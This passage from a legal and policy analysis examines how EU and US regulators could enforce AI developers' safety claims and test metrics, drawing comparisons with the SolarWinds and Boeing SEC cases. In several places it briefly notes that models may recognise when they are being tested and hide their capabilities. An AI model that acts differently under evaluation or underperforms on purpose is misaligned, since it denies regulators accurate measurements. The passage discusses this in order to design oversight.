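The provision is narrower than California's in another respect. Article 91 links these fines to companies' answers to Commission requests, so they probably don't cover a false sentence in a public system card, which SB 53 could cover. The AI Office can get around much of this limit by requesting the test report behind a public claim. If the company hands over a report containing the same false figure, it has supplied incorrect information.

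The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The same maximum applies if a provider breaks the Act's other rules for these models, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission must show that the provider was at least negligent, which is easier to prove than scienter. It has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

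#### Testing the model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and source code, as well as every level of access that the provider's own staff have. Evaluators may also "inspect and modify the system state" while they use the model, which could let them suppress its awareness of being tested.

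The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluation. Without this power, a company could read the test questions and train its next model on them. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could make suitable experts harder to find, because much of the expertise is in organisations that already work with the developers.

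#### Ordering changes

Article 93 allows the Commission to request safety mitigations, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The text does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, though a company would surely challenge a recall based on little evidence. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

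One clause of the article lets the Commission order a provider to comply with the rules on documentation, copyright and legal representation in Articles 53 and 54, but, oddly, it does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. To enforce those duties, the Commission has to fine the provider, require mitigations after an evaluation, or restrict the model.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27. The amendments did not change the compute threshold, the fines or these powers over models.

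### The Code of Practice and who picks the numbers

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

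Under the Safety and Security chapter, each signatory writes a framework that divides systemic risks into tiers. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory may use different acceptance criteria if tiers would not suit them. Tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level.

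The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

The provider chooses the quantity, the test, the value and the margin. One company could set its top hacking tier at 50% on a set of simulated attacks and another at 90%, and both tiers would be measurable. The chapter sets no maximum failure rate and does not specify how closely two testers must agree before a tier counts as measurable. Anthropic could argue that a panel of experts can measure whether a model has crossed CB-2, even though a second panel might reach the opposite verdict.

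The chapter sets stricter rules for how companies test. Evaluations must be reproducible and draw out at least as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Testers must also try to prevent the model from hiding what it can do. Unlike SB 53, the chapter requires independent outsiders to run evaluations too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

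Signatories send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In it, they have to justify their decision that the risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to the trigger that Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to name. But signatories have to publish at most a summary of the report, so the public may not see them.

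Breaking the Code is not itself an offence under Article 101. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption that a signatory complies. A company that ignores its own tier loses its easiest way to show compliance, but the Commission must still prove that the company broke the Act. In California, by contrast, a company's failure to follow its framework is itself a violation.

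### How a binding number could arise

EU product law usually takes its numerical requirements from technical standards. The European Ombudsman traces this practice to 1985, when the EU began limiting legislation to "essential requirements" and leaving technical details to European standards bodies. A company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers, though it can also comply in other ways. A standard for hacking tests would still give a judge an outside definition to work from, as SAE's standard did for "Level 4".

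The European Commission requests these standards and monitors the drafting, but does not write them. The standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were so late that the EU postponed the rules that depend on them to December 2027 and August 2028. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. The Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a standard is published, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated December 2, 2026, still listed signing the Code among the normal steps to compliance.

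The Omnibus keeps the Commission's duty to request standards for general-purpose models where applicable. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called it unclear whether a new paragraph on standards replaced the existing ones, which include that duty. Replacing them would have made a standard less likely, but the official text only adds a paragraph.

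The Commission can write "common specifications" itself, but only after it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. A provider that did not follow the specifications would have to justify an alternative at least as good. Such specifications are probably the strongest route to a common metric under the present Act.

The Commission can also amend parts of the Act through delegated acts, which Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks for identifying models with systemic risk. These changes would determine which models the strict rules cover but would not set a required level of safety. A separate power to prescribe measurement methods mainly concerns computing power and energy use.

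The Commission's power to update Annex XI, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, may be more useful. For models with systemic risk, the list already includes evaluation results. The Commission could arguably add the score on a specific test, run in a set way, and then compare companies directly. It probably could not use the same power to ban models above a given score, because delegated acts may change only "non-essential elements" of a law.

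| Route | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of compliance; other methods allowed | None apparent for general-purpose models |
| Common specifications | Follow them or justify an equivalent | Available only if a standards request fails |
| Delegated act | Binding, within narrow subjects | Threshold still 10^25 |
| Commission approval of the Code | Would have given the Code "general validity" in the EU | Abolished by the Omnibus |
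| Common rules in place of the Code | Binding | Available if the Commission finds the Code inadequate; it found it adequate in August 2025 |
| Guidelines | Show how the Commission reads the Act, but do not bind courts | Published in July 2025 |
| Commitments from one provider | Binding on that provider | None announced |

The last route may be the quickest. A company can offer specific measures during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding, much as NHTSA did with Cruise's safety metrics.

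### When the company and the AI Office get different results

Suppose a provider defines a hacking tier that a model reaches when it completes 30% of simulated network attacks without help. The model completes nine of the provider's 40 attacks, so the provider reports 22.5%, below the tier's threshold. The AI Office then runs 40 attacks of the same kind, and the model completes 15, or 37.5%.

That gap does not show that the report was false. If the model's true success rate were 30% in both sets of tests, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance almost one time in five. With the same percentages from 400 attacks in each set, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

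Even with the small samples, the provider still has a problem, because its own test could not establish that the model's success rate was below 30%. Nine successes out of 40 give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 38%. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. The reported figure would be true, but the conclusion would be poorly supported, and the AI Office could use that weakness as evidence that the provider had not assessed the risk properly under Article 55.

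If both sides had run 400 attacks, the cause of the gap would decide the case:

| What the AI Office discovers | Likely classification | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's logs record 150 successes, but it reported 90 | False information | The logs, the answer to a formal request, and at least negligence |
| The provider tested an earlier version and did not disclose this | Misleading information | Which version it tested, and that the report implied otherwise |
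| The AI Office gave the model more computing power and better tools | A difference of method, if the provider's set-up was realistic | For a breach, that competent testers would have used a stronger set-up at the time |
| The model performs better once evaluators suppress its awareness of the test | Possibly nobody's fault | For a fine, that the provider had seen signs of the problem and ignored them |

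The third row would probably lead to the longest dispute. Both results could be correct, because a model's measured ability can change with the computing power testers allow it. The Commission would have to prove what the state of the art required when the provider ran its tests, and without a published testing protocol, each side would bring its own experts. A provider could avoid much of this dispute by specifying the computing power and tools for testing in the definition of the tier.

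Reaching the tier would not itself be illegal, because a company may sell a model above a tier if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. If this provider had already installed the higher tier's safeguards, its mistake might have few consequences.

The Commission can also act without first proving its case about the report. To request mitigations, it needs an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern, and 150 successful attacks out of 400 might be enough, whatever the company believed. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine, which the court may cancel, reduce or increase.

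### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One group of requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission has not named them. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

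According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". The Act lets a company decline to answer a simple request about some AI systems, but Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, whose providers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall or fined any provider under these rules since then.

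Information may also come from inside the companies. The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel for employees and, unlike SB 53's whistleblower protections, for contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain about that company. The AI Office's complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of model providers, so a group like the Midas Project would have to report a broken safety commitment another way.

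#### What the critics want

Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Defenders can answer that the Code is voluntary and describes what the Commission expects in more detail than the Act does. Meta's objection still has some merit, because a company that doesn't sign the Code has no other detailed description of what counts as "adequate" compliance.

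The Trump administration objects to the EU's digital rules more broadly. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. A large AI fine could provoke a similar reaction, which gives the Commission a political reason to prefer negotiated commitments. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam also expects orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, but thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

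Safety groups worry that the Commission will be too cautious. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations sent it a letter urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years, and that regulators should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

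A Commission official had told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, but Regnier's September warning was much sharper. The August requests partly follow Touzet's advice, since they went to leading developers and asked about outside evaluations. Touzet's six-month period ends in early February 2027. If the Commission imposed a first fine by then, one for a false or incomplete answer would be easier to defend in court than one for inadequate mitigation, because the Commission could compare the answer with the company's records without first establishing how much risk is acceptable.

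## The US federal bills of 2026: whether an American regulator could require metrics

No American agency can demand access to a frontier model, test it and fine its developer, as the European Commission now can. Three proposals in Congress would change that: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that under each of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ most over who would decide what to measure.

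### What the FRONTIER Act would measure

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. She published a summary of the revision on November 19 but had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The provisions described here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), except on state law, where the revision made a major change.

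The July text does not require anyone in government to choose a test. Developers set their own "risk thresholds", as they do under SB 53. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed private verifier. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and an under secretary of commerce decides whether they are adequate. Two verifiers could use different tests, and a developer could hire the one whose test is easier to pass. The under secretary has some control over this, because a verifier loses its licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it passed turn out to be too dangerous.

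The verifier has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To do this, the verifier needs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If the benefits were worth $50 billion and the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass at any probability below 5%. Verifiers can't get that probability from any set of virology questions or simulated attacks, so two careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from identical scores.

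The bill is more demanding about disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". With each new model, a developer must publish its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in a machine-readable format. The largest developers' verifiers must report at least every six months.

The July text's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. A developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or convey a false impression, but this covers only the report published with a new model. A careless falsehood in that report would be lawful, and so would a deliberate one in an interview. The bill keeps SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, though a knowingly false statement would rarely qualify. A stricter rule applies when the largest developers report to the Commerce Department on a verifier's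 findings. Any "material misrepresentation or omission" in such a report is a violation, and the clause does not mention knowledge. A knowing lie in the report could also be a crime under section 1001.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court accepted that a false test result is a continuing violation for as long as it stays in a published report, the penalty for one year could reach $365 million.

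The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules and would have to review those on safety frameworks every year. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it. If more efficient training let dangerous models fall below the threshold, only Congress could bring them back under the law.

The bill may also give officials a reason not to publish a test. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the secretary has published methods that bear on that finding, the department must first apply them to the developer's conduct and include the results with its decision, but if not, it only has to give written reasons.

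### Licences and government testers

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under a licensing system, any score the regulator asks applicants to show becomes a required metric, and a developer that lied about it could hardly deny that the lie was material.

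The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released a draft on December 2. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government-set standards. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), violations would carry civil penalties.

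The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. A limit on computing power would be easy to check, but a limit on the growth of capabilities would depend on an uncertain estimate, as Anthropic's threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress does. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in March 2027, government testing would start around September 2028. The secretary of commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately.

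| | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who sets the standard | Developers choose thresholds; verifiers propose metrics for approval | The regulator that approves releases | The government |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order | Refusal of approval | Block on release; emergency order |
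| Stronger state laws | Barred on three subjects; the November revision would let them stand | Survive | Survive |
| Status, early December 2026 | In House committee since July; revision announced | Just introduced | Discussion draft |

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but calls the timing of any law uncertain.

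### What would happen to state laws

Federal law can override state law. Section 9(b) of the July FRONTIER text would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If that bar covered SB 53's false-statement rule, which applies to careless falsehoods, the federal rule replacing it mostly would not apply to them. California's suit against OpenAI would be less likely to be overridden, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws such as the Unfair Competition Law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

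Trahan's revision would instead set a floor, letting states keep laws "more protective" than the federal one. That phrase could cause disputes, because SB 53 covers more statements than the July text and does not require proof of knowledge, but the federal daily penalty is larger. A judge who compared the laws clause by clause would keep California's rule, while one who compared them as a whole might not.

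Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and that inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is strongest for metrics. If California, New York and Illinois each required a different hacking test, nobody could compare the scores, and developers would pay for three tests. The argument is much weaker for rules against false statements, since a company can obey all of them by telling the truth. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected on the same panel to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

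California may soon go further than its current laws. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the governor's recommendation that the state be able to cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. That cap would be a measurable limit, and a federal law that set only minimum standards would probably leave it in force. Wiblin thinks the courts are a bigger threat to California's rules than Congress is.

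The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. An agency generally needs power from Congress to pre-empt state law, as it does to require a metric.

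### Whether an agency would have the authority

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and no statute clearly allows a federal agency to set safety metrics for frontier AI. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but the deadline is binding only if a law supports it.

Earlier administrations looked for authority in older statutes. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial readiness, to order developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule or a court had reviewed it. The SEC can require disclosures that protect investors, and it might try to use that power to require companies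 to disclose failure rates for AI safeguards. Its 2024 rule on climate disclosures is a discouraging precedent, since opponents sued immediately and the SEC stopped defending the rule a year later.

#### Reading a vague law

If Congress passed the July FRONTIER text and the under secretary then banned the release of any model that completes more than half of a standard set of simulated cyberattacks, a developer would argue that Congress never authorised such a rule.

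Until 2024, a court would have accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ruled that judges must find the best reading themselves. The government could require herring boats to carry observers, but it had also made the owners pay up to about $700 a day for them, which the statute did not clearly allow. The Court did not decide who had to pay. A bill that puts evaluators inside AI companies should therefore specify who pays them.

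The decision still lets agencies make some choices. If Congress tells an agency to do what is "appropriate", or to define a term, a judge checks only that the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and reasoned sensibly. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary set "minimum requirements for assessments". A rule that every verifier must run the same hacking test and report the score would fit those words quite well. The 50% limit would not fit, because the bill leaves thresholds to developers and lets the government stop a model only in an emergency.

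The limit would also be open to challenge under the major-questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The EPA had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction", a phrase the Court thought too vague to support so large a change. A ban on the leading AI models would probably count as a major question, while a duty to report one more test result probably would not. MONITOR and SAFE are in a stronger position here because their sponsors plainly intend the government to be able to refuse a release.

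#### Defending the number

Even with clear authority, the agency would have to show that its metric was not "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the evidence, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the facts support its decision. In that case, NHTSA had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts because it concluded that the belts might do little good, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

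A court would not strike down a required metric just because experts disagreed about it. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court let an agency rely on the reasonable opinions of its own specialists even if a judge found the other side more persuasive. But an agency still has to answer serious objections. In 2024 the Court suspended an EPA smog plan because the agency had not properly explained whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

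For the hacking rule, the under secretary would have to explain why the limit was 50% rather than 40%, and how the test accounted for models that recognise when they are being tested. The agency would have a reasonable defence if it acknowledged that models can do this and required testers to look for it, but would probably lose if it ignored the problem.

A court can also reject a metric because it measures the wrong thing. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's standard for coarse dust because the agency had chosen a measure that also counted fine particles. The amount of coarse dust allowed in a city's air therefore depended on how much fine dust was there. A biology test that combined textbook knowledge and practical laboratory skill in one score would be open to a similar challenge if a regulator used it to ban models that help people make weapons.

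### Making a company publish a score

A law that makes a company publish something also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because the disclosure was "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

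*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court sided with the centres because the notice concerned the state's services rather than their own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court added that it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

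In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that a law making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation probably violated the First Amendment, because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested political questions. A month earlier, the court had blocked a requirement that websites assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material and record their conclusions for the state. That requirement resembles an order to describe how dangerous an AI model is.

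A defender of AI disclosure laws could answer that those cases concerned lawful speech on websites, while a model's ability to break into a computer network is a property of a product. That is a good distinction, but it does not make every statement about danger factual. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because the EPA and others disagreed with an international agency that had called it a probable carcinogen. A required warning that a model is a serious biological danger would face the same objection while experts dispute the claim.

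| What the law makes a developer publish | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The model completed 15 of 40 attacks in the standard test" | Factual, so the law has a good chance under *Zauderer* |
| "The model's hacking danger rating is High", on a scale the government designed | Depends on whether the rating only restates a score or implies a disputed judgement |
| "We consider this model's risk of catastrophe acceptable" | An opinion, so the law would be much harder to defend |

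Even the first version carries some risk, because courts disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies outside advertising. The government could avoid much of this risk by collecting the results and publishing its own rating, since the company would not have to express the opinion. The July FRONTIER text follows this approach only partly, because it would require the largest developers to publish a verifier's criticism on their own websites.

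#### The xAI case

The closest ruling on AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought xAI had not specified clearly enough which secrets it would lose, and he treated the summaries as facts about a product rather than opinions about which data companies should use.

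That reasoning would help a regulator that wanted to require test scores. A score is at least as factual as a description of training data, and it reveals less about how a company built its model. But the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which decided *X Corp.* The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

Congress could make the appeal irrelevant by overriding AB 2013. The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before they separated out the FRONTIER Act, would have done so for three years, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

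### Four forms a metric could take

Congress could write a number into the statute. A court cannot strike down an act of Congress for being arbitrary and capricious, and it would be clear what Congress had authorised. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut some pollutants by 90% within about five years. Manufacturers missed the original deadlines, but the target led them to adopt catalytic converters. But AI tests become outdated much faster than Congress amends laws, as OpenAI's repeated changes to its hacking tests showed. Congress can also get a number wrong. The July FRONTIER text prints its computing threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. A judge would surely correct that, but might not notice if a statute said 40% instead of 60% by mistake.

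An agency could set the number by rule instead. Rulemaking is the best choice for a pass mark because the agency can hear from experts, publish its reasons and revise the figure when the evidence changes, but it is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Even a rule finished in 180 days might rely on tests of models that companies had already replaced.

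Third, the law could name a test and let a standards body keep it current. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed something similar in October. Under her framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair in January.

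Specialists could replace a test as soon as models became too capable for it, without waiting for Congress. However, when a federal agency adopts an outside standard in a rule, it normally adopts only one edition and needs a new rule to adopt the next, so Congress would have to state that developers must use NIST's latest version. Giving this job to NIST would also be safer than giving it to a private group, because courts are suspicious of laws that let private companies regulate their competitors. Developers employ many of the people who understand these tests, so they could still greatly influence a government standard.

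The last option is a duty to run a set test and report the result, with no pass mark. This is the easiest to defend in court, because it requires companies only to disclose a fact and bans nothing. It also suits the present state of the science, since officials do not have to decide which score is dangerous. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, under a law that sets no limit on the amounts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and a duty to report test results would be a small political step beyond them.

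A developer could report a very poor score and release the model the same day. Customers might avoid the model, but a high score for hacking ability could also attract some of them. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring an outside review when a score crosses a threshold, though the agency would then have to justify the threshold too.

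## SolarWinds and Boeing: claims enforced without an agreed measure

No American law yet makes developers run a specified test and report the score, so enforcers have to work with whatever a company chose to say. The SEC relied on company statements in cases against two companies outside AI. It sued SolarWinds, a software maker, over descriptions of its own security, and it accused Boeing of misleading investors about an airliner's safety after a fatal crash. Neither case required the SEC to measure security or safety. Boeing paid $200 million, while the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds without recovering any money.

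### What survived against SolarWinds

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' main product, which potentially gave them access to thousands of its customers. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password practices, its access controls and how it developed software. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025), the SEC had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual in Brown's position.

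Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024.

| What the SEC challenged | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Security Statement, on access controls and passwords | Survived |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed as puffery |
| The announcement of the attack in December 2020 | Dismissed, because the SEC relied on hindsight about an investigation that was still under way |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed, because these concern financial transactions, not flaws in software |
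| Procedures for telling management about incidents | Dismissed, because two misclassified incidents did not show a systemic failure |

The surviving claims concerned practices that an investigator could check. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave many employees administrator rights they did not need, and that one server had the password "solarwinds123". Engelmayer could compare those allegations with the Security Statement without deciding how secure a software company ought to be. He also treated the website as part of the "total mix of information" available to investors, although the company had not written it specifically for them. A court could treat an AI developer's system card the same way.

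The evidence was weaker than the allegations. In 2025 the SEC acknowledged, in a list of facts that both sides accepted, that SolarWinds did assign access according to people's roles, enforce complex passwords and test its software for vulnerabilities. This doesn't quite prove that the Security Statement was true, because a company can enforce complex passwords on most of its systems and miss a server. The Statement didn't specify what share of systems these practices covered, so the parties could still have argued about whether a reasonable reader would take it to mean all of them.

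No court settled that argument. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said it had acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The agency's leadership had changed by then, and Tannenbaum and Rudawski see a wider retreat from cases about subtle flaws in disclosure. Investors had more success than the SEC, as SolarWinds had agreed in 2022 to settle their suit for $26 million.

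### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, bad sensor data repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down.

On November 27, 2018, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Earlier that month, its Safety Review Board had determined that repeated MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue", partly because pilots might have little time to react. Engineers had concluded that the software needed a redesign, and senior executives knew about the board's finding.

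Drafts of the press release were damaging evidence. According to the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo, some versions mentioned a planned software update, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, suggested removing it. He also asked for details from the crash investigation that pointed to the pilots and the airline's maintenance. The final version did not mention MCAS. Boeing's shares rose 4.8% afterwards, although the whole market rose sharply that day.

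About six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts that "there was no surprise or gap" in how the plane had passed certification. Boeing's own review had found that the process complied with federal rules but that the paperwork had gaps, including no recorded reason for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Muilenburg had also seen a 2016 chat in which Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, described finding in a simulator that MCAS worked at much lower speeds than he had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Forkner wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the lower speeds.

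A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. The SEC's case depended on what investors would have wanted to know about the chat, not on whether he had committed a crime, so the acquittal did not undermine it. That September, the SEC (2022) announced that Boeing would pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC accused them only of negligence. The money went into a fund for investors who had bought between November 28, 2018 and October 17, 2019, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2024).

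#### Why investors found the first statement harder to attack

A month before the settlement, Judge John Tharp had dismissed investors' fraud claims about what Boeing said in the weeks after the first crash. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), he found that the investors had not alleged what Muilenburg knew about MCAS at that time. Tharp thought it more likely that executives had made careless mistakes after lower-level employees gave them false information. He also refused to treat the software fixes as evidence that Muilenburg knew the plane was unsafe, since that could discourage companies from repairing dangerous products.

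Several statements made after the second crash survived, because the investors alleged that Muilenburg had learned of Forkner's chat in February 2019.

The SEC had two advantages over the investors. It could obtain internal records during its investigation, and it could sue under negligence provisions that private investors generally cannot use. But because the case settled, no judge ruled on the SEC's argument. Boeing could have claimed that "as safe as any airplane" was puffery, and Tharp had already found some of the company's affirmations of safety too vague to support the investors' allegations.

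### Turning an assurance into facts

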